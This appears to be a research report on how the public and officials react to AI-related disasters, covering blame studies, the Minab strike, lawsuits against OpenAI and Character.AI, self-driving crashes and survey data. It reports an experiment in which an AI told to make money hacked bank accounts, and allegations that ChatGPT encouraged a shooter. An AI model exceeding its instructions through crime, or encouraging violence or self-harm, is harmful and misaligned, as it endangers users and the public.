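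Most of this disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Liu compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a person, while Awad and Beckers asked people to divide the blame for a failure that the two had shared. People can be angrier at a machine's mistake than at a person's and still blame the person who was supposed to be supervising it. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in which the human did not supervise the machine and each acted independently, in settings that included medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

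Blame therefore seems to depend most on how independent people think the machine is, and experiments with more recent kinds of AI support this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 people, of bank lending mistakes where it was unclear who was at fault. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. This was true even when participants had to imagine being the employee.

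In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts. The 50 participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure. They also rated it better able to foresee the outcome, by 68 points to 38. The sample is small, but the result suggests that when AI agents go beyond their instructions, their users will take less of the blame than human operators have taken for autopilots.

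When people blame an AI, they can end up blaming its maker less. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people who saw an AI's mind as more human-like blamed it more, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgment blamed the AI system less. That is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people blame an AI more when they forget who built it.

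Courts can't hold an AI at fault, so jurors who blame one must assign that fault elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. In the first round, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. They were then told that the law didn't allow this and had to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Verdicts may therefore not show how much jurors blamed the technology.

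All these participants judged invented cases, mostly minutes after reading them. Awad and Beckers asked how guilty one car or its maker was, and a person can blame one car without becoming afraid of self-driving cars in general.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all and said there were grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

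President Trump at first blamed Iran for the deadly school strike there. By late March, trade press articles such as *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) were connecting the strike with AI. In the most detailed account, from Bloomberg, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the school as a target.

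These are reports of what investigators think, and the Pentagon has made no public finding. It opened an inquiry in March but delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Newsweek* reported that it had published no results by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

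David Petraeus, a retired American general, has also said he believes that a human made the final decision at Minab. If so, an officer may be legally responsible but may not have had a real chance to catch the error. *Newsweek* reported that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, though many people would have been working at the same time. If the public judges officers as Beckers's participants judged drivers, it will make little allowance for that pace.

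Blaming only the software is an equally easy mistake. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, lists all the causes that Bloomberg reported but names only AI in its headline. Blaming the software could reduce the blame on the people who cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff. With so many candidates for blame and no official finding on who or what was responsible, Minab seems more likely to harden views of the war and the Pentagon than to create lasting fear of AI. A published finding that Maven picked the school and nobody checked would change that assessment.

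### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State

Governments have taken action against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after two shootings by people who had used the chatbot, even though a mass shooting has an obvious culprit. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over suicides linked to the chatbot.

The first case concerns a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In July, the province hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for these because it had walked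 away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September, the province announced that it would file its own suit in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

The other case concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman suing OpenAI in federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of the company, widened it to possible criminal charges, and sued on 1 June 2026.

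None of these filings establishes that ChatGPT contributed to a death. British Columbia's claim is about what a company did with information it held, and the natural remedy would be a duty to report threats. The claim that a chatbot encouraged a killer gives people more reason to worry about other chatbots, because it concerns how the product itself behaves.

Officials have already called for measures that go beyond the original events. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the Tumbler Ridge case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" for AI and online platforms (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). In Florida, Uthmeier said in early September that he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot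 companies abetting crimes*). Later that month, he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is part of the June lawsuit (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). It goes further than the grounding of the 737 MAX, which stopped airlines from flying one existing model but didn't stop Boeing from designing others. But it targets only one company, and it reflects the view of an elected official, which the public may not share.

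The lawsuits could do more to sustain public concern than the shootings did, because they will keep producing hearings and rulings long after the news coverage would otherwise have ended. They may also force OpenAI to hand over internal records. In the Horizon case, litigation revealed what the Post Office and Fujitsu had known about the system's bugs, which sub-postmasters had been reporting for years without being believed.

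## What happened after people were killed by self-driving cars?

Self-driving car crashes are the closest thing so far to repeated tests of how the public reacts to an AI focusing event. Each had a date, a victim and an identifiable machine, and pollsters were already asking Americans about the technology. Uber and Cruise each gave up on self-driving cars within a few years of a bad crash, but the rest of the industry kept growing. No single crash clearly raised public fear for more than about a year.

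The cases differ in who was supposed to be driving. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving are driver-assistance systems, so a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Robotaxis, such as those run by Google's sister company Waymo, usually have nobody at the wheel. The Uber car was a test vehicle that drove itself while an employee supervised.

### The Tesla crash of 2016

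On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, but the public learned the details only on 30 June (Dawid, *Will First Fatality Affect the Development of Self-Driving Cars?*, 2016). The crash therefore did not meet Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers find out at the same time, and Tesla had more than seven weeks to prepare its account.

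NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed Brown to stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla made the system's warnings stricter and kept selling it.

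The Tesla crash made many people aware of self-driving cars but put few of them off. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed car owners a few weeks before the news broke and again in July. Interest in self-driving cars fell by about three points between the surveys, according to CIO's *U.S. driver interest in self-driving cars dips slightly after Tesla crash*. Awareness of the technology rose by about ten points, Fortune (2016) reported, and a separate survey by the Boston Consulting Group found no significant change in opinion over the year.

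### Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and each change reset its prediction of her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and they had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The employee at the wheel was looking at her phone.

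NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes an investigation that covered the software, Uber's supervision of its safety drivers, its safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

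Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days, and the company stopped its tests everywhere else. Uber resumed testing on a small scale that December and sold its self-driving division to a competitor two years later. A few other companies, including Toyota, paused briefly. Waymo did not, and nine months after the crash it launched a paid robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe.

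When Herzberg was killed, Congress was considering a bill to make it easier to put self-driving cars on the road. The House had passed it in September 2017, but several senators had blocked it over safety and security concerns, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018). Its sponsors kept pushing for it after her death, but it expired at the end of 2018. The crash probably made the bill harder to pass, but it had stalled before then.

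### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise said little in public about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not disclosed it at their first meeting, while Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings and nobody had pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but not Waymo's, citing both the safety of Cruise's cars and misleading statements.

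Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide. Before the end of the year, its chief executive resigned and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes Cruise's exit to the collision, but General Motors blamed cost and competition. The two explanations are hard to separate because Cruise lost about a year to the scandal while Waymo was expanding.

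The story stayed in the news for fourteen months, mostly because of what Cruise had told officials. California did pass a law in 2024 that lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules, but the law was a response to wider complaints about robotaxis and allowed them to keep operating.

### Waymo and Tesla since 2025

In January 2025, a speeding human driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car.

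A fatal crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began much as Cruise's had in San Francisco. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that a human driver hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. EVWire reported that the robotaxi had slowed to about 5 mph and the man struck its left rear side. It stopped immediately, and he later died in hospital. The outcome for the victim was worse than in San Francisco, but the crash doesn't seem to have done Waymo comparable damage. The Waymo did not run the man over or drag him, and there was no dispute about missing video.

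Waymo's most closely investigated collision happened on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had stepped out quickly between stopped vehicles. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had been travelling at 17 mph. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that the company told NHTSA about the collision the same day. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

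In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. The cat's death also caused an outcry and calls for tighter regulation, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Other incidents in 2026 hurt nobody but embarrassed the company:

- In April an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which swept it into a waterway. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the AI Incident Database.
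- In Dallas a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026).
- Waymo stopped using highways and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones. It was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

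The industry kept expanding despite this. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that, at about the same time, Waymo opened its Dallas service to the public, Amazon's Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas, and Tesla added new areas.

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported incidents in Austin between their launch in June 2025 and January 2026. Most of the recent ones were low-speed bumps, but Tesla later revised one report to say that someone had needed hospital treatment (AutoConnectedCar, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, 2026). The deaths have instead involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems. In June 2026, a car reportedly on Autopilot crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Popa, *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home*, 2026). *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's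 data showed driver assistance was on when one of its cars killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey. In October, a Tesla reportedly in Full Self-Driving mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a California highway (Barmann, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, 2026).

These deaths seem to have attracted far less attention than Herzberg's. They were not the first of their kind, and each had a human driver to blame. Courts have sometimes blamed Tesla as well. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned it a third of the fault for a 2019 death and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

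### Did people become more afraid?

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Best-known crash since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | (first survey) |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Tesla, Florida |
| Late 2017 | 63% | none comparable |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber, Tempe |
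| Early 2019 | 71% | none comparable |
| 2021 | 54% | none comparable |
| 2022 | 55% | none comparable |
| 2023 | 68% | none comparable |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, San Francisco |
| 2025 | 61% | none comparable |

The figures for 2016 and early 2017 come from Automotive Fleet and The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*. The two figures from before and after the Tempe crash come from AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The 2019 figure is from *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, and the later ones are from Teslarati (2024) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

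After the Tempe crash, fear of self-driving cars rose 10 points in AAA's surveys, from 63% to 73%, and 8 of those points remained about a year later. The share retained, 0.8, is higher than for Three Mile Island or 9/11, but it depends heavily on the baseline. The 63% was the lowest figure AAA had recorded, 15 points below the previous survey. If the baseline is instead the average of the three surveys before the crash (72%), fear hardly rose. But if fear really was falling quickly in 2017, the crash may have interrupted that decline, in which case its effect was larger than 8 points.

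Other polls confirm the initial jump. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in January to 50% two weeks after Herzberg's death. By then, 60% had heard at least something about the crash. A Tesla on Autopilot had also crashed in California in the meantime, killing its driver, and that crash may have caused some of the increase.

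The best evidence on how long the effect lasted comes from a survey that was already under way when Herzberg was killed. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,409 responses from Americans, collected from about two weeks before her death until the end of April. Trust, acceptance, perceived safety and general impressions of the technology all fell significantly after the crash. Perceived safety had still not recovered when the survey ended, but the other three returned to their earlier levels in about a month.

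This seems to conflict with AAA's figures, but AAA asked about fear of riding, which is probably closest to perceived safety. People may have gone back to approving of self-driving cars in general while remaining less willing to ride in one. The survey ended six weeks after the crash, so it can't show whether perceived safety recovered later.

The largest rise in fear in AAA's series, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, did not follow any single crash as famous as the one in Tempe. Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive research, said he had not expected such a large change but mentioned the number of high-profile crashes. After the Cruise collision in autumn 2023, the next survey found slightly less fear, so there was no increase whose duration we could measure. A brief rise could have disappeared before AAA asked again.

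The share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 73% in 2018 to 61% in 2025, but trust also fell, which makes the decline in fear less encouraging for the industry. In 2018, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13% would trust one in 2025, which leaves about a quarter who were neither trusting nor afraid. Either many people had become undecided, or AAA had changed how it offered that answer.

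News coverage faded sooner than fear did. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving incidents in a database built from media reports, and found that the surges in coverage after the 2016 and 2018 deaths subsided within 6 to 12 months. Coverage also poorly reflected how often the cars crashed, since the monthly number of incidents in the database was barely correlated (0.12) with the number of collisions that companies had to report to California.

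### Why did companies suffer more than the technology?

Regulators could stop one company without stopping its rivals. After Arizona suspended Uber and California suspended Cruise, people had less reason to demand action against the other companies. Abraham and colleagues point out that a few identifiable corporations run self-driving fleets under government permits, so officials know which company to contact. They contrast this with deepfakes, which anonymous people make with freely copied software. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they estimate that the risk from deepfakes jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months.

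Each crash also had one victim, or at most a few, and a detailed explanation specific to one company. Uber had disabled a safety feature and failed to supervise its drivers, and Cruise had misled officials. Rivals could truthfully say they had done neither. Distancing themselves from Cruise was especially easy, because its dishonest report to a regulator was not evidence of whether their own software worked. Waymo appears to have learned from this, since it contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica collision and then published its own account. But a company could suffer even without concealment, as Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona before anyone had established what it had known.

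The comparison with human drivers has become much more favourable to the industry. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) noted that about 100 other people died on American roads the day Herzberg died. This was a weak defence at the time, because American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles and self-driving cars had driven far less than that. By 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes Waymo had reported over seven months and concluded that the company probably couldn't have prevented most of them. The estimates are Waymo's own, but this independent review makes them easier to believe.

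Familiarity has probably helped less so far. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people are less likely to ride. Even if riding caused the whole gap, it would have raised the national share who are that comfortable by only about 2 points, from 5% to 7%, because so few people have ridden. Another survey, by Batur and Pendyala (2026), found that about one in fourteen people had ridden, which hardly changes the result. Overall, 71% of Americans told Pew they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car.

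Public acceptance therefore doesn't explain the industry's growth. Most Americans were wary of self-driving cars before Herzberg's death, and most still are. They can also choose not to ride in one, and people who feel able to avoid a risk have less reason to campaign against it. Pedestrians can't avoid the risk that way, and in AAA's 2018 survey 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle.

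### How far does the comparison with other AI incidents go?

A fatal car crash is familiar and happens in one place, and people don't expect the same car to go on to kill thousands. Even when software was driving, a crash therefore has little signal value, meaning that people are unlikely to see it as a warning of worse to come. An AI system that broke into a hospital's computers or helped somebody make a pathogen would be much harder to compare with an ordinary accident, and people could reasonably take it as a sign of something worse. The mild and mostly temporary reactions to self-driving crashes are weak evidence of how people would respond to such an incident.

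The survey questions were also about riding in self-driving cars or sharing the road with them, not about AI in general. Someone who read about the Tempe crash could have become more worried about automated weapons or medical software, and none of these polls would have measured that.

An incident in China suggests what might produce a broader response. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time on the streets of Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later the government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. This stopped every company from adding cars or expanding to new cities, which no American crash has done. China's central government can impose such a suspension far more easily than American regulators can, and it may have had other reasons.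 But the failure also differed from a crash because it hit many cars at once. A fleet that runs the same software can fail all at once in a way that human drivers don't, and so can the many copies of a widely used AI model.

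## How much do images and the identity of the victims matter?

A photograph can cause a huge public reaction that is almost over within six weeks. The best-measured case is the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned on 2 September 2015 while his family was trying to reach Greece. More than 20 million people on social media saw the picture of his body on a Turkish beach, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed about 250,000 people, and monitoring groups had published the rising toll for more than four years with little response.

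Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" jumped, then fell over the following weeks, but stayed above their August level through the end of September. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees four weeks before the photograph appeared, so its daily records show the reaction in more detail.

| Period | Average donated per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
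| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Six weeks after | 57,990 |

Only about 1% of the rise remained after six weeks, although large numbers of refugees were still arriving in Sweden. But the number of people signing up to donate monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none had cancelled by January. Monthly payments continue after donors stop thinking about the problem, much as the government agencies in Downs's account outlast public attention.

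The photograph probably didn't cause the whole increase, because television cameras were also filming refugees walking from Budapest towards Austria that week. Donations are also a measure of generosity rather than concern. Still, *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* points out that the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016 received much less coverage and no comparable response from politicians.

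The photograph had its most lasting effect in Canada, where the Kurdi family had hoped to settle. An election was less than seven weeks away, and refugees became a major issue in it. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* reports that Canada then resettled some 40,000 Syrians over two years. It also cites a survey of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees, in which 83% said the boy's death had influenced their decision at least somewhat. People aren't very good at reporting their own motives, but the timing supports their answers. Canada had let private groups sponsor refugees since the 1970s, so a few weeks of strong feeling were enough to fill an existing programme.

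### Remembering a disaster and fearing a technology

Film seems to have more effect on which disasters people remember than on which technologies they fear. The airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, in front of newsreel cameras. A radio reporter, Herbert Morrison, recorded a distraught commentary that stations broadcast the next day. Thirty-six people died, and almost two-thirds of those on board survived. Four years earlier, the American naval airship *Akron* had crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing 73 people, but no camera was nearby and few people remember it today.

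Film footage explains why people remember the *Hindenburg*, but it is a weaker explanation for the end of passenger airships, which people often blame on it. Although the footage can't have helped, Britain had already abandoned its own airships after the unfilmed crash of the R101 in 1930. The US Navy also gave up building large rigid airships after losing the *Akron* and its sister ship. Aeroplanes were about to replace airships across the Atlantic anyway, and Pan American began carrying passengers on that route in 1939.

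The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. One of them was a teacher, Christa McAuliffe, so many schools were showing the launch live. Most adults saw the breakup only in replays, but they saw it many times. Polls afterwards found large majorities of Americans wanted the shuttle programme to continue, and flights resumed after 32 months. Few viewers expected ever to board a shuttle, so the disaster gave them little reason to fear for themselves.

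People's memories of the disaster were also less accurate than they believed. The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students the morning after the disaster how they had heard the news, and asked 44 of them again about two and a half years later. On a seven-point scale of accuracy, the students scored 2.95 on average, and a quarter of them scored zero. Most of the students were confident in what they remembered. So people's claims that they will never forget an event are weak evidence that they remember it correctly, and weaker evidence that they still worry about it.

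Fear can also last when there are few images, as it did after the nuclear accidents. Radiation is invisible, and the Soviet government released few pictures of Chernobyl at first. The 9/11 attacks were filmed and the fear lasted, but Americans had other reasons to stay worried, above all that the people behind the attacks were still at large. These are only a handful of cases, but the footage doesn't seem to be what kept people afraid in any of them.

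### Is one victim more powerful than many?

Psychologists have two related ideas about why one drowned boy might move people more than 250,000 deaths. The *identifiable-victim effect* is that people are more willing to help a specific person than anonymous people in a statistic. *Psychic numbing* is that people's feelings weaken as the number of victims grows.

In the standard experiment on identifiable victims, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) let people donate up to $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story removed most of the difference.

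Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israelis to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight. The total needed was the same in both cases, and people gave more to the single child. But when other participants had to choose between one child and the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven. People evidently care about the number of victims when they can compare, but news usually arrives one story at a time, which makes comparison difficult.

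Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested numbing by asking how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to judge the proportion of lives saved rather than the number.

Most of these findings have not held up well. An atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment and one to repeat the experiment with the sick children, and both failed, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* and *The "identified victim" effect*. The second attempt, with 1,835 American participants against little more than a hundred in the original, found that people would give about the same to one child as to eight, with or without names and pictures. The donations were imaginary and capped at $5, and many participants offered the maximum,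 which weakens this test. But an earlier analysis of 41 pooled results also found only a very weak effect (a correlation of 0.05), and the three largest experiments in it found almost none.

The evidence for numbing is mixed. *Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports five new studies with 4,799 people. Two confirmed one of the original results. The other three tested whether people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. Participants preferred to save lives in the larger group, the opposite of the original finding.

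Evidence from real donations doesn't support the theory either. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more money when they seemed to be for larger groups of victims. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review of research on giving found that the identifiable-victim effect had failed in field experiments. However, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations*, which combines 21 earlier reviews, still recommends that charities emphasise individual beneficiaries. Those reviews rest mostly on published studies, which tend to exaggerate effects. The effect may also be real but limited to certain conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*, found it in people they had put in a bad mood, but not in those they had put in a good mood.

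*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that a picture of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. This result fits the Kurdi case better than the others do. Stronger feeling might be enough to make people read and share a story, even if they do nothing more. But none of these experiments checked how people felt a year later, and all of them measured sympathy, which people can feel for a victim without thinking that the same thing could happen to them.

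### Which victims hold attention?

The victims who attract sustained attention tend to be children, people who did not choose the risk, and people the audience can imagine being or knowing. The history of AIDS in the United States illustrates the first two. Ryan White, a schoolboy from Indiana with haemophilia, caught HIV from a contaminated blood product, and his school barred him from class in 1985. Congress named its main law on AIDS care after him in 1990, a few months after he died aged 18. By then AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, most of them gay men or people who injected drugs, and many politicians had been slow to help them. Congress could agree on White's name for the law, but his story did not produce it alone, because activists had fought for funding for years.

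Some experiments suggest that similarity to the victims matters. In the failed replication with the sick children, the only difference was that Americans offered less when the children were Russian. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that people's brains responded surprisingly little to lives lost abroad, according to UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises*. A brain scan can't show how worried someone will be next year, but the result is consistent with Alexandrova's finding that EU leaders were more likely to discuss disasters close to Europe. It also suggests that Americans will identify less with the children killed at the school in Minab than with a single teenager in Florida.

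The victims' similarity to the audience may matter most because it affects an incident's signal value. Parents who hear that a product harmed a child like theirs learn about a possible risk to their own household, which they don't learn from news of a famine or a distant war.

Bereaved families can keep a story in the news after reporters would have dropped it. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, and four years later Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. Relatives of people killed on 9/11 campaigned for the commission that Congress later set up. Families of the 737 MAX victims were still fighting in court against Boeing's deal with prosecutors in 2025, more than six years after the first crash. Companies can't easily dismiss relatives as activists or competitors, and relatives don't lose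 interest when news coverage fades. But these are the families who succeeded, and many others must have organised and got nowhere, so these examples don't show how much difference organising usually makes.

### Teenagers and chatbots

The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots have nearly all of these features. Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people also use for company or advice.

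| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies in Florida |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, who died that April in California, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify to a US Senate subcommittee |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
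| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agree to settle with several families |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

The public learned of both deaths four to eight months later, mainly through the lawsuits. The filing of a lawsuit can therefore be the focusing event, and the family's lawyers choose when to file and which messages to quote.

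The deaths also had unusually high signal value for parents. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, so parents could reasonably wonder what messages their own children were getting from one.

The legal response came quickly by American standards. California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Campaigners had a head start because parents and lawyers had spent years accusing social media companies of harming children, and some of the same lawyers brought the chatbot cases.

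Setzer's death was still having consequences more than two and a half years later, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, but the lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the filing. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the service if nobody made an acceptable offer. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) listed high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, stresses that the company was still losing a great deal of cash. Those losses seem the better explanation, though the lawsuits can't have made it easier to find investors. Headlines still connected the bankruptcy to the lawsuits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for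 bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) introduced the company as one that families had sued over their teenage children's suicides and self-harm.

The settlements may shorten news coverage because they avoided a trial at which jurors and reporters would have gone through the messages line by line. The cases against OpenAI could still go to trial.

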